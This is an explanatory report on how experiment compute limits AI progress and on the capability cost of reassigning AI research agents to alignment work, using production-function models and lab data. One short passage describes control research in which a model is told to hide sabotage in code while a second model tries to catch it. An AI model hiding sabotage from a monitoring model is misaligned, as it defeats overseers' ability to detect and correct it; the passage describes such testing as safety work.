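# Experiment compute as a limit on AI progress, and the capability cost of moving AI research agents to alignment work

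## What a frontier lab's chips and research agents do

Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. The two main inputs to their research are research labor, which is the thinking and coding done by people or machines, and compute, which usually means time on specialised computer chips. Until about 2025 people supplied nearly all of the research labor. A growing part now comes from research agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as writing code, running experiments and analysing results with little human help. In August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, according to Soni's (2026) Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*.

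A lab can assign these agents to help make its next model more capable or to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. Moving agents from capabilities to alignment could slow capabilities progress a lot if research labor is scarce, but might slow it only a little if chips are scarce and labor is plentiful.

### Where capability gains come from

A lab can make its models more capable in two ways. It can use more training compute, meaning chip time for the main training runs of the models it releases or uses. Or it can make algorithmic progress, which means finding methods that produce a more capable model from the same training compute. Algorithmic progress includes improvements to the design of the network, the training recipe, the choice and filtering of data, and the tasks on which a model practises, as well as code that trains the same model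 in fewer chip-hours.

The gains from the two sources multiply. If a lab uses four times the training compute, and its new methods need half as much compute to reach any given capability, it does as well as a lab that used eight times the compute with the old methods.

Training compute has mostly grown because labs bought or rented more chips. For frontier models, it grew by a factor of about four to five a year up to May 2024, according to *Training compute of frontier AI models* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. This figure is old and useful only for the order of magnitude. Extra research agents do little to increase training compute, at least in the short run, because their research doesn't give a lab more chips, but they can speed up algorithmic progress.

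An algorithmic idea usually starts as a hypothesis about one part of the training recipe. Suppose a researcher suspects that a different schedule for adjusting the network during training would let it learn more from the same data. A person or an agent writes the code. The lab then trains two small models, one with the change and one without, on the same data and with the same chip time, and compares how well they predict text that neither has seen. These small tests use far less compute than a full training run, because compute grows roughly with the size of the model times the amount of data. A model one-thirtieth the size, trained on a thirtieth of the data, needs about a nine-hundredth as much compute.

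Many ideas fail at this point. The rest go through a series of larger tests, because a gain in a small model can shrink or vanish in a large one. Researchers compare the gain across sizes and extrapolate to the size they care about. If they don't trust the extrapolation, they need a near-frontier experiment, one that is a large fraction of the size of the largest training runs, and a lab can run only a few of those. Ideas that pass go into the next main run, along with many other changes.

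Most progress comes from this routine, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes as scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. It notes that ideas on the order of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. Each round of the routine needs both chips and researchers. Tadepalli (2026) says in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers need chips to tell good ideas from bad ones, and that chips have no tests worth running unless researchers supply them. There is agreement on this, but not on how far more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other.

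### Four uses of the same chips

A frontier lab uses its chips mainly to train models (training compute), test research ideas (experiment compute), run research agents (agent compute), and serve finished models to customers. Experiment compute covers everything from the smallest comparisons to near-frontier experiments. Agents use chip time for every line of code they write and every result they read.

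Agent compute is the newest of these and is growing quickly. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson calculated for Epoch AI that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently doubled about every month.

Real compute accounts need more than four categories. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a scheme under which labs would log and disclose their compute, and it adds categories for classifiers that detect misuse and for idle chips, including spares, chips that are down, and new racks not yet in use. It also groups several activities that look alike from the outside under "internal inference". For example, an agent writing code for a researcher and a model practising tasks during its own training both produce text, but the first is agent compute and the second is part of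 a training run or an experiment.

A frontier lab's chips are largely interchangeable. Anthropic moves work among three kinds of chip, from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and uses the same capacity for model development, internal work and customers, according to *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, Sozai's summary of a podcast interview with the company's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao. Rao also said that Anthropic keeps a minimum of compute for model development even when this makes customers harder to serve, according to Podcast Digest's summary of the same interview. So agents and experiments can compete for chips, and a lab that runs more agents may run fewer experiments as a result.

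### How labs divide their compute

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a snapshot of its operations that contains the most recent figures from inside a lab. In one week of July, about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety research. Soni reported that about 12% of the compute used for research that AI carried out itself went to safety research.

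Neither percentage separates experiments from training runs or from running agents. Together, though, they give a rough upper limit on the compute used for AI-run research. If that compute is part of the research total, it can't have been much more than half of the total, because 12% of half the total is already the full 6%.

Anthropic called the figures conservative, with some reason. It counted work that advances safety and capability equally as capability work. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), it also left out the compute for safety classifiers and noted that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so a share of compute is a poor guide to total effort. "Safety" is also a wider category than alignment, so alignment research in the strict sense may have made up less than the 6%.

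The best figures on how labs divide compute between research and customers are for 2025. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used about half of its compute that year for research and development, including training, and about half to serve its products. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, more than half of it on research and training, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

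Figures for 2024, unlike later ones, distinguish experiments from main training runs. OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute that year, and research and development took a larger share of its compute than in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that most of this research compute went to experiments and other research, and only a minority to final training runs. It sees the same pattern at other labs. The pattern is consistent with the view that the shortage of chips mainly limits labs' experiments, but it doesn't prove it, because a lab might devote much of its compute to experiments and still get a good deal more out of them with more research labor.

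Compute spending has since grown so much that the old shares may no longer hold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to a November entry in Epoch AI's *Publications*. Outsiders also have few ways to check how a lab classifies its work. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that labs regularly report how they split their compute and that independent auditors verify the reports. For now, the published numbers come from one lab's account of one week, press reports of spending, and Epoch AI's estimates based on such reports.

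### What research agents do well and badly

Agents do best where someone else has set the goal and a program can score the result. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025 its model averaged about a threefold speed-up, and in April 2026 a newer one reached about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Agents are weaker at judging which problems matter, which results to trust, and when an approach is a dead end. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its system can now carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities and decide which ideas to pursue. Even well-defined work often fails. Udinmwen (2026) reports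 that OpenAI's agents complete only 46% of research tasks of two to four hours. By Anthropic's estimate, its model Claude was "leading" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, and was fully autonomous in none of it. The exact percentage deserves some caution because Claude itself did the rating, using task descriptions that Anthropic had drawn from internal records. According to Globaia's summary, the independent evaluator METR had access to Anthropic's data and staff for some months and concluded that AI working entirely on its own cannot yet add anything of great significance to the most important parts of model training.

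Counts of agents, such as Anthropic's 30,000, therefore overstate the research labor they supply. OpenAI's research organisation runs 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday, but *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this measures running time. An agent can run for eight hours and produce nothing useful.

### Alignment research, and moving agents to it

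Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and how to find out when they don't. Some researchers try to work out from a network's internal activity what the network represents and how it arrives at an answer. Other work tests safeguards. For example, a team might instruct one model to hide sabotage in the code it writes, have a second model review the code, and count how often the second model misses the sabotage.

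Researchers in another branch study how people can supervise systems that know more than they do. As a stand-in, they have a weaker model supervise a stronger one. In April 2026 Anthropic published the results of giving this problem to a group of its agents. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute, or some $22 an hour. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, but the agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which suggests that alignment ideas, like capabilities ideas, can work in small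 tests without carrying over fully to large models.

Diversion means moving research agents from capabilities research to alignment research. An agent is a copy of a general model with instructions, tools and access to chips, so in the simplest case a lab diverts it by giving it a different assignment. OpenAI has pointed out that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. The following example uses some invented numbers to show the scale. If safety's 12% share of compute also held for the number of agents, about 3,600 of Anthropic's 30,000 would do safety work. Moving a quarter of the remaining 26,400 would add 6,600 and nearly triple the safety group.

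Labs can also find resources for safety without diverting them from capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that can take compute for safety from either capability research or its customers. In that model, taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Diversion slows capabilities progress because it takes resources from capabilities research, and the percentage slowdown is its capability cost.

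Alignment research and capabilities research are hard to separate. For example, training on people's ratings of a model's answers came largely out of alignment research, and it became a standard step in making chatbots useful. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, consider an exact classification infeasible and would rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than miss real capabilities work. A lab that moves agents to alignment work therefore loses somewhat less capabilities progress, since part of what the agents find may improve its models anyway.

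The argument for moving AI research agents to alignment work is that the chips available for experiments and training limit capabilities progress, so beyond some number, extra agents add little to it. A lab could then reassign those extra agents without weakening its competitive position much, provided that the chips they run on would not have contributed much more to capabilities if used for something else.

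## The argument for diverting agents, and how to calculate the cost

### Where the argument comes from

In many plans for making very capable AI safe, a lab uses AI to solve alignment once the AI can do research but before it is dangerous. Dickens (2025), in *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?*, doubted that labs would do this. Labs already employ many human researchers, most of whom work on capabilities, and Dickens saw no reason for a lab to treat AI researchers differently. Dickens expected the second-placed lab to be a few months behind at most, so the leader would keep saying that it couldn't spare its AI for alignment.

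The replies to this post, from April 2025, contain an early form of the argument for diversion. One commenter imagined a lab that spends 5% of its resources on alignment and keeps that share once AI does the research. Alignment might still keep pace with capabilities, because the AI systems working on it would improve as the problem got harder. It might even gain ground, since alignment research seemed to be limited more by labor than by compute, and pure theory could in principle solve a large part of the problem. In an imagined dialogue, also in the replies, Bob worries that AI will speed up capabilities so much that there won't be time to solve alignment. Alice answers that AI could speed up alignment by a similar amount, or by more, because compute bottlenecks would hold back capabilities research more than alignment research.

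One commenter in the discussion doubted that alignment research needs little compute, and quoted Anthropic researchers who had estimated that finding every feature in one of their models would take much more compute than training the model had.

Alice's answer covers the case where alignment keeps a constant share of the lab's resources. The argument for diversion is that the lab can raise that share and lose little capabilities progress if capabilities research already has more labor than its chips can run experiments for. That would meet Dickens's objection on its own terms. A lab with a rival a few months behind might accept losing one or two weeks of progress a year, but would be much less likely to accept losing two months.

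The labs describe redirecting resources to alignment and security as their strategy for the risks that their research creates, according to the notes to *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan is 'use AI to make AI safe'*, an interview recorded in October 2025. None had by then committed to redirecting a specific fraction of its AI labor.

### Three premises

The argument depends on three claims.

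1. With experiment compute fixed, extra research labor adds little to capabilities progress.
2. The agents are surplus, so the chips they run on would also add little if the lab used them for something else.
3. Alignment research can make use of the extra labor without needing much scarce compute.

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a later statement of the idea, adds the caveat that extra labor may speed up progress less where progress depends mostly on having more compute. But extra labor might also make the compute go further, through better experiments or more efficient ways to train and run models.

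METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest thing to a test of whether extra labor still helps. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck ahead for the next year. This appears to count against the claim that extra labor adds little, but it is hard to know how much weight to give it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks.

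Experiment compute may also not have stayed fixed. Tadepalli points out that a lab whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments, and he calculates that allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. If he is right, METR observed the combined effect of more labor and more chips, while the argument for diversion concerns the effect of more labor without more chips.

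The claim that agents are surplus needs separate evidence, because an agent that adds little may still be using chips that could run experiments. It is also in tension with the claim about labor, because the scarcer experiment compute is, the more an agent's chips would be worth if the lab used them for experiments. Both claims can hold only if the agents use few chips compared with the experiments. Anthropic's published measurements don't separate agent compute from experiment compute, so they can't show whether this is true. Anthropic also expects its numbers to shift if labs coordinated on the pace of development, so its present split may partly reflect competition.

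The Anthropic trial in which agents nearly closed the gap between a weak supervisor and a strong model used only about $18,000 of compute, which suggests that alignment research may not need many chips. It is less clear whether more and better agents would keep producing useful results. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, disputes the assumption that alignment research mainly lacks capable researchers and will therefore speed up as AI improves. Some forecasters have relied on that assumption to predict that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of six to twelve months. If the assumption is wrong, diverting agents could slow capabilities research only slightly and still do little for alignment. The capability cost doesn't depend on how useful the alignment research would be, so it can be calculated separately.

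### The Cobb–Douglas function

Economists use production functions to describe how inputs combine to give an output. Here the output, Y, is the pace of algorithmic progress, and the inputs are research labor, L, and experiment compute, K. We can set all three to 1 at a starting point, say a lab's staff working without AI and the lab's experiment compute at that time. L = 10 then means ten times as much research labor as at the start, and Y = 3 means algorithmic progress is three times as fast.

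The simplest function in common use is the Cobb–Douglas function:

Y = L^a × K^(1 − a)

The number a is the labor exponent. When labor rises by 1% and experiment compute stays fixed, algorithmic progress speeds up by about a%. The two exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which discusses an Anthropic model called Mythos, reasons that if every employee worked X times faster and had X times the experiment compute, research would go X times faster. This describes the pace at a given moment and doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find as research goes on.

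With equal weights (a = 0.5), ten times the labor makes progress 3.2 times as fast, and a hundred times the labor makes it ten times as fast. Each added worker increases the speed by less than the one before, but with enough labor, progress can reach any speed on the same chips.

If the lab diverts 20% of its research labor, L becomes 0.8 × L, so Y is multiplied by 0.8^0.5, which is 0.894. Algorithmic progress therefore slows by 10.6%. This percentage doesn't depend on the original amount of labor, so it is the same whether the lab has ten times its starting labor or a million times.

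The size of the slowdown depends on the exponent. Redwood Research uses 0.55, which is a guess, and regards both 0.3 and 0.7 as somewhat plausible. The same diversion slows algorithmic progress by 6.5% if the exponent is 0.3 and by 14.5% if it is 0.7.

### The CES function and its ceiling

Cobb–Douglas has no way to represent the idea that chips can run short in a way that no amount of labor will fix. The CES function can:

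Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

CES stands for "constant elasticity of substitution". The parameter α sets the relative weight of the two inputs, and ρ controls how easily one can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements, meaning more of one makes the other more valuable but can't fully make up for a lack of it. As ρ approaches 0, σ approaches 1 and the CES function approaches Cobb–Douglas.

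Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies this function to AI research with a weight of 0.5. The values of ρ it works through include −0.2 (σ of about 0.83) and −0.4 (σ of about 0.71). The second σ is close to an estimate for labor and capital in American manufacturing that Epoch AI had used as a guide.

To find the ceiling, keep K at 1 and let L grow. Because ρ is negative, L^ρ gets smaller as L gets larger. At ρ = −0.2, for example, it is 0.63 when L is 10, 0.40 when L is 100, and 0.06 when L is a million. In the limit it vanishes and takes labor out of the formula altogether, which leaves

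Y = 0.5^(1/ρ)

At ρ = −0.2 this is 0.5^(−5) = 32, and at ρ = −0.4 it is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 6. So with the starting stock of chips, algorithmic progress could never go more than 32 times as fast as at the start if ρ = −0.2, or about 6 times as fast if ρ = −0.4, however many agents the lab ran and however clever they were.

The ceiling is not quite literal because, as Forethought notes, agents with unlimited labor could in principle replace experiments by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. But it does help researchers judge which values of an obscure parameter are plausible. Forethought finds a limit below ten times today's pace implausible, given how much an unlimited supply of excellent researchers could do to shrink experiments, stop bad ones early and speed up code. By that reasoning −0.4 is too low, and Forethought guesses that the value is between −0.2 and 0.

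The labor exponent, which is a constant in Cobb–Douglas, falls in the CES function as labor outgrows compute. With K = 1 and a weight of 0.5, it is

L^ρ / (1 + L^ρ)

The elasticity of algorithmic progress with respect to labor starts at 0.5 for any ρ. At ρ = −0.2, it falls to 0.39 when labor reaches ten times its starting level and to 0.28 at a hundred times. At ρ = −0.4, it falls to 0.28 and 0.14 at the same levels of labor. With ρ = −0.4 and a hundred times the starting labor, an extra 1% of labor speeds up algorithmic progress by about 0.14%, compared with 0.5% at the start.

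### Why this isn't the argument about an intelligence explosion

Most of the writing on compute bottlenecks is about whether a software intelligence explosion can happen, rather than about moving AI research agents to alignment work. A software intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI algorithms, which produces better AI, so progress keeps accelerating with no additional hardware. People who doubt that this can happen often say that a shortage of compute for experiments would stop it. Someone can consistently reject their argument and still think that moving agents to alignment work would slow capability progress only slightly.

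At ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 32, so research can speed up a great deal before limited compute stops the acceleration. Forethought expects bottlenecks of about this strength to matter little until research labor has grown by several factors of ten, and gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could produce the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute in under a year. Yet at this value of ρ, the labor exponent falls from 0.5 to 0.28 by the time labor has grown a hundredfold. A lab early in an intelligence explosion could therefore find that diverting some of its agents slows its capabilities progress much less than it would have at the start.

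Cobb–Douglas implies no ceiling, but an explosion may still fail to happen because each new idea takes more work than the last. Diverting agents to alignment work would then slow capability progress just as much, even without an explosion.

The difference is partly one of time. Both production functions describe how labor and compute determine the pace of progress within a single period, while an explosion depends on what changes from one period to the next. For instance, if algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments of a given capability on the same chips. Forethought relies heavily on this effect when it argues against the bottleneck, but the effect makes little difference to how much progress a lab loses this month by moving agents to alignment work this month.

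### What it costs to divert a fifth of the labor

Here is the CES calculation for a lab that has a hundred times its starting labor, with ρ = −0.4. 100^(−0.4) is 0.158. Averaging this with 1, the value for compute, gives 0.579, and raising 0.579 to the power of −2.5 gives 3.92, so the lab makes algorithmic progress 3.92 times as fast as at the start. If it diverts 20% of its labor, L falls from 100 to 80. The same steps then give 0.173, 0.587 and 3.79, so algorithmic progress slows by 3.1%.

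The table has the results for all three functions. Each arrow shows the pace before and after the diversion, as a multiple of the starting pace.

| Function | Pace at 10 times the labor | Slowdown | Pace at 100 times the labor | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb–Douglas, equal weights | 3.16 → 2.83 | 10.6% | 10.00 → 8.94 | 10.6% |
| CES, ρ = −0.2 | 2.77 → 2.54 | 8.4% | 5.99 → 5.62 | 6.3% |
| CES, ρ = −0.4 | 2.45 → 2.29 | 6.3% | 3.92 → 3.79 | 3.1% |

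Only complementarity makes the capability loss from diverting agents shrink as their number grows. In the bottom row, the loss halves as labor rises from ten to a hundred times the baseline. In the top row, it stays the same, so a lab would not reduce the loss by waiting until it had more agents.

Even with strong complementarity, diverting agents slows progress less than under Cobb–Douglas only if labor has grown faster than compute. Suppose ρ is −0.4 and the lab has increased both its labor and its experiment compute tenfold. The ratio of labor to compute is then unchanged, the labor exponent is back at 0.5, and a 20% diversion slows algorithmic progress by 10.8%, slightly more than under Cobb–Douglas. Tadepalli's point about incentives matters here because if labs respond to more research labor by buying chips to match, they may never accumulate the surplus of agents that the argument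 depends on.

The functions also have limits. Economists usually estimate ρ in settings where the ratio of labor to capital changes by a factor of about two, while the right-hand side of the table applies it to changes of up to a factor of a hundred. Redwood Research puts some trust in its Cobb–Douglas formula for increases of up to about thirtyfold, and less beyond that. ρ may also change over time. Forethought cites the economist Chad Jones's hypothesis that a sudden influx of labor runs into bottlenecks at first, and that these ease once people have invented ways of working that suit the new mix. On that view, surplus agents would be most common just after a lab had greatly increased its number of agents. They would become scarcer as the lab reorganised its research around them, which fast-thinking agents might do in days or weeks.

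### All the agents together, and the last ones added

The total contribution of a lab's agents is a poor guide to what the lab would lose by diverting some of them. In the bottom row of the table, a hundredfold increase in labor has made algorithmic progress nearly four times as fast, so a lab that lost all the extra labor would lose about three-quarters of its pace. But the last fifth of the labor accounts for only 0.12 of the total gain of 2.92, or about 4%. Valuing those agents at the average contribution would overestimate the loss nearly fivefold.

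So evidence such as METR's that AI has greatly accelerated a lab doesn't refute the argument for diversion. METR compared the pace of progress with the earlier pace, which measures the total contribution of AI help. Surveys that ask employees how much AI speeds them up have the same limitation. Estimating the value of the last fifth of that help from either source requires assuming a production function, and the choice of function determines most of the answer.

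The argument for diverting agents holds only if the percentage of research pace lost keeps shrinking as labor grows. Showing that the last agents are worth less than the average agent isn't enough, because that is also true under Cobb–Douglas. In that model, at a hundred times the labor, the last fifth of the labor supplies about 12% of the gain, well below the 20% that an average fifth supplies, but diverting it still slows research by 10.6%.

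### Faster workers and more workers

A worker who is ten times as fast can get much more done than ten workers at normal speed. Some research steps must happen in order, because a researcher can't plan the next experiment before seeing the result of the last, and having more people wait for that result doesn't produce it any sooner. Ten workers also have to divide up the work, explain things to each other and avoid doing the same job twice.

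Redwood Research measures what AI adds to a lab in two ways. Serial labor acceleration is how many times faster every employee would have to work without AI to match the benefit of AI. Parallel labor acceleration is how many times larger the workforce would have to be without AI to match that benefit, if the new employees had similar skills and knew the company equally well. A parallel acceleration is worth much less than a serial acceleration of the same size. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a tenfold serial acceleration as a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. She doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research as much as AI has.

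L in Redwood Research's formula and in Cotra's calculations measures serial labor, while diverting agents mostly reduces parallel labor. If a lab moves 20% of its agents to alignment work, the remaining agents work as fast as before, but there are fewer of them. The move should therefore reduce L by less than 20%.

One way to write this is L = N^λ, where N is the number of agents and λ, between 0 and 1, measures how well adding agents substitutes for making each agent faster. Suppose λ is 0.5, a value invented for illustration. Removing 20% of the agents then reduces L by 10.6%. Under Cobb–Douglas with equal weights, this slows algorithmic progress by 5.4%, compared with 10.6% when λ is 1. With ρ = −0.4 and labor at a hundred times its starting level, lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 reduces the slowdown from 3.1% to 1.5%.

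This discount applies best when the lab takes some agents from large groups that are trying many variations of an idea at once. The exception is an agent that writes a researcher's code while the researcher thinks about something else. That agent makes the researcher faster, so a lab that took away everybody's assistant would lose serial speed.

A headcount of agents therefore can't go straight into the formula as L, and neither can the share of work that AI does. Redwood Research warns that AI doing 90% of the work can, depending on how the work is counted, be far less useful than making everyone ten times as fast.

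### From algorithmic progress to weeks lost

Capabilities progress also comes from training compute, which forecasters combine with algorithmic progress in a measure called effective compute. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines the growth in effective compute from one model to a later one as the factor by which a lab would have had to increase training compute to match the later model's performance using the earlier model's algorithms. The definition allows the lab about three months to adapt those algorithms to the larger scale.

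Diverting agents slows algorithmic progress but does not affect the growth of training compute. Redwood Research estimates that algorithms supply about two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs about one-third. In its example, accelerating serial labor fourfold makes algorithmic progress about 2.15 times as fast. Overall progress is then roughly 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3).

The capability cost is two-thirds of the slowdown in the table only at the starting pace, where a 10.6% slowdown gives a cost of 7%. Once agents have sped up algorithmic progress, it makes up more of the total, so the capability cost is closer to the full slowdown. Under Cobb–Douglas at ten times the labor, algorithms contribute 2/3 × 3.16, or 2.11, and training compute still contributes 0.33, for a total of 2.44. The diversion lowers the total to 2.22, so the capability cost is 9.1%.

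Multiplying a capability cost by 52 gives the delay in weeks after one year. At a cost of 9.1%, the lab ends the year 4.7 weeks behind where it would otherwise have been. This ignores compounding, since slower progress also means weaker agents for the next round of research.

| Function | Capability cost at 10 times the labor | Weeks lost per year | Capability cost at 100 times the labor | Weeks lost per year |
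|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb–Douglas, equal weights | 9.1% | 4.7 | 10.1% | 5.2 |
| CES, ρ = −0.2 | 7.1% | 3.7 | 5.8% | 3.0 |
| CES, ρ = −0.4 | 5.3% | 2.7 | 2.8% | 1.4 |

In these figures, a 20% cut in agents counts as a 20% cut in L. With the invented discount for parallel workers, the largest figure falls from 5.2 weeks to 2.7, and the smallest from 1.4 to 0.7.

The calculation also works backwards, from an observed acceleration to the labor needed to produce it, which roughly indicates where a lab now stands in the table. Cotra estimates that for AI to double the overall pace of progress, algorithmic progress must be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, because it is only part of the total. She widens this range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty. Under Cobb–Douglas with equal weights, the labor needed is the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or 4 to 9 times the starting level. She then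 raises her estimate to about 10 times, since a lab that has been moving faster for several months has used up its easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

Other estimates of the labor needed for the same doubling vary widely. Redwood Research's formula gives a serial labor acceleration of about 5.3 times, and it reports that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives about 8. Anthropic suggested in its document on Mythos that doubling the pace would take about ten times the uplift it had observed. Its staff survey had put that uplift at about four times, so the requirement would be around 40. Redwood Research is very skeptical of this figure, and it is unclear what Anthropic's survey measured. But if doubling the pace does take 40 times the labor, and algorithms supply two-thirds of progress, the labor exponent is only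 about 0.25. Diverting a fifth of the labor would then slow algorithmic progress by about 5%, half of what Cobb–Douglas with equal weights predicts.

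## Estimates of how well research labor substitutes for experiment compute

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, August 2025) gives the first estimates of σ from AI labs' own data, based on what four labs paid for staff and chips and how much of each they used. Whitfill and Wu analysed the data in two ways. Labor and experiment compute were strong substitutes in one analysis, with a σ of 2.58, and close to perfect complements in the other, with a σ of about zero.

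This difference matters a lot to a lab considering diverting agents. Suppose a lab has ten times its starting labor and its progress follows a CES function with equal weights. If σ is 2.58, diverting a fifth of the labor slows algorithmic progress by 16%. At a hundred times the starting labor, the slowdown is 19%, because progress depends more on labor as the lab adds more of it. If σ is zero, the diversion does not slow progress at all, because only the supply of chips limits it.

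### What labs bought as prices changed

Suppose researchers' wages double relative to the price of chip time. A lab that wants its research done as cheaply as possible will then use more chip time per researcher. How much more depends on how well chips can stand in for people. For a CES function the relationship is

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where K is experiment compute, H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. If σ is 0.5, a doubling of w/r raises compute per employee by 41%. If σ is 2, compute per employee quadruples. With data on these four quantities over several years, σ is the slope of a fitted line.

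Whitfill and Wu gathered 27 observations, each for one lab in one year. DeepMind's run from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI's from 2016, Anthropic's from 2022 and DeepSeek's from 2023. Each lab has its own constant in the equation, so lasting differences between labs don't affect the slope. Whitfill and Wu count only human labor because they assume AI contributed nothing to the labs' research before 2025.

Over that decade, chip time became much cheaper relative to wages. The labs increased their compute per employee by more than the change in relative prices, so compute took a growing share of research spending. Firms do this when two inputs are substitutes, and this pattern produced the estimate of 2.58.

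The other version starts from a problem with this reasoning. As a lab's models grow, so does the compute it needs for a useful test, and an experiment that was near the frontier in 2019 is tiny today. So Whitfill and Wu replaced experiment compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, which is its experiment compute divided by its training compute. They multiplied this by a factor for what researchers can learn from smaller tests. If a test at a thousandth of full size is as good as the real thing, the factor is 1,000. As long as the factor stays constant, it has no effect on the estimate of σ. The equation becomes

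ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) × ln(T) + constant

where T is training compute.

By this measure, the price moved in the opposite direction. A near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages because training runs grew faster than chip time got cheaper. If labs could easily replace experiments with people, they would have sharply cut the number of experiments per employee. The actual labs cut back much less, so the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

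The table gives both estimates and the checks on them, with standard errors in brackets.

| Data or method | σ, compute version | σ, near-frontier version |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
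| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The last row addresses the possibility that something else drove both wages and compute per employee. If researchers became better at using chips, for example, labs would have paid them more and given them more chips, without substituting one for the other. To guard against this, Whitfill and Wu used only the part of the change in relative prices that local wages for skilled workers could predict. The results hardly changed, although local wages predict relative prices much less well in the near-frontier version.

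One of Whitfill and Wu's checks doesn't quite agree with their main results, although they regard all the checks as consistent with them. Calculating compute prices differently lowers the σ of 2.58 to 0.89, which would make research labor and compute slight complements but is hard to distinguish from the Cobb–Douglas value of 1.

The standard errors in the table leave out most of the uncertainty from guesswork in the data. When Whitfill and Wu accounted for it by adding random noise to each variable, the standard errors on the main estimates rose to 0.66 and 0.42. The 95% ranges still don't overlap, since the range for the compute version starts at about 1.3 and the range for the near-frontier version ends at about 0.7. Forethought's best guess is a ρ between −0.2 and 0, or a σ between 0.83 and 1, which lies between the two ranges.

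### Why neither figure settles the matter

The near-frontier version has the worse data. Labs don't publish their experiment compute, so Whitfill and Wu relied on a news report that OpenAI's research compute in 2024 cost a third as much as its training compute, and applied this ratio to every lab in every year. The ratio determines the number of near-frontier experiments, so that number never changes in their data. The estimate of zero therefore means only that, for training runs of a given size, headcount barely responded to relative prices. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, which alone produces much of the model's very close fit. Whitfill and Wu warn that the near-frontier estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed a lot over time. The one-third figure is doubtful even for OpenAI in 2024, since Epoch AI estimates that most of its R&D compute that year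 went to experiments and other research.

The other inputs are rough too. Headcounts include operations and product staff. Wages come from DeepMind's and OpenAI's accounts where possible, and otherwise from job postings, salary websites and news reports. Training compute comes from public estimates for notable models, which leave out much of the compute used. For OpenAI, they imply research compute worth roughly $30 million over 2023 and 2024, although its reported spending in 2024 alone was at least $1 billion. An error this large need not bias σ if it is equally large every year, but nobody knows whether it is.

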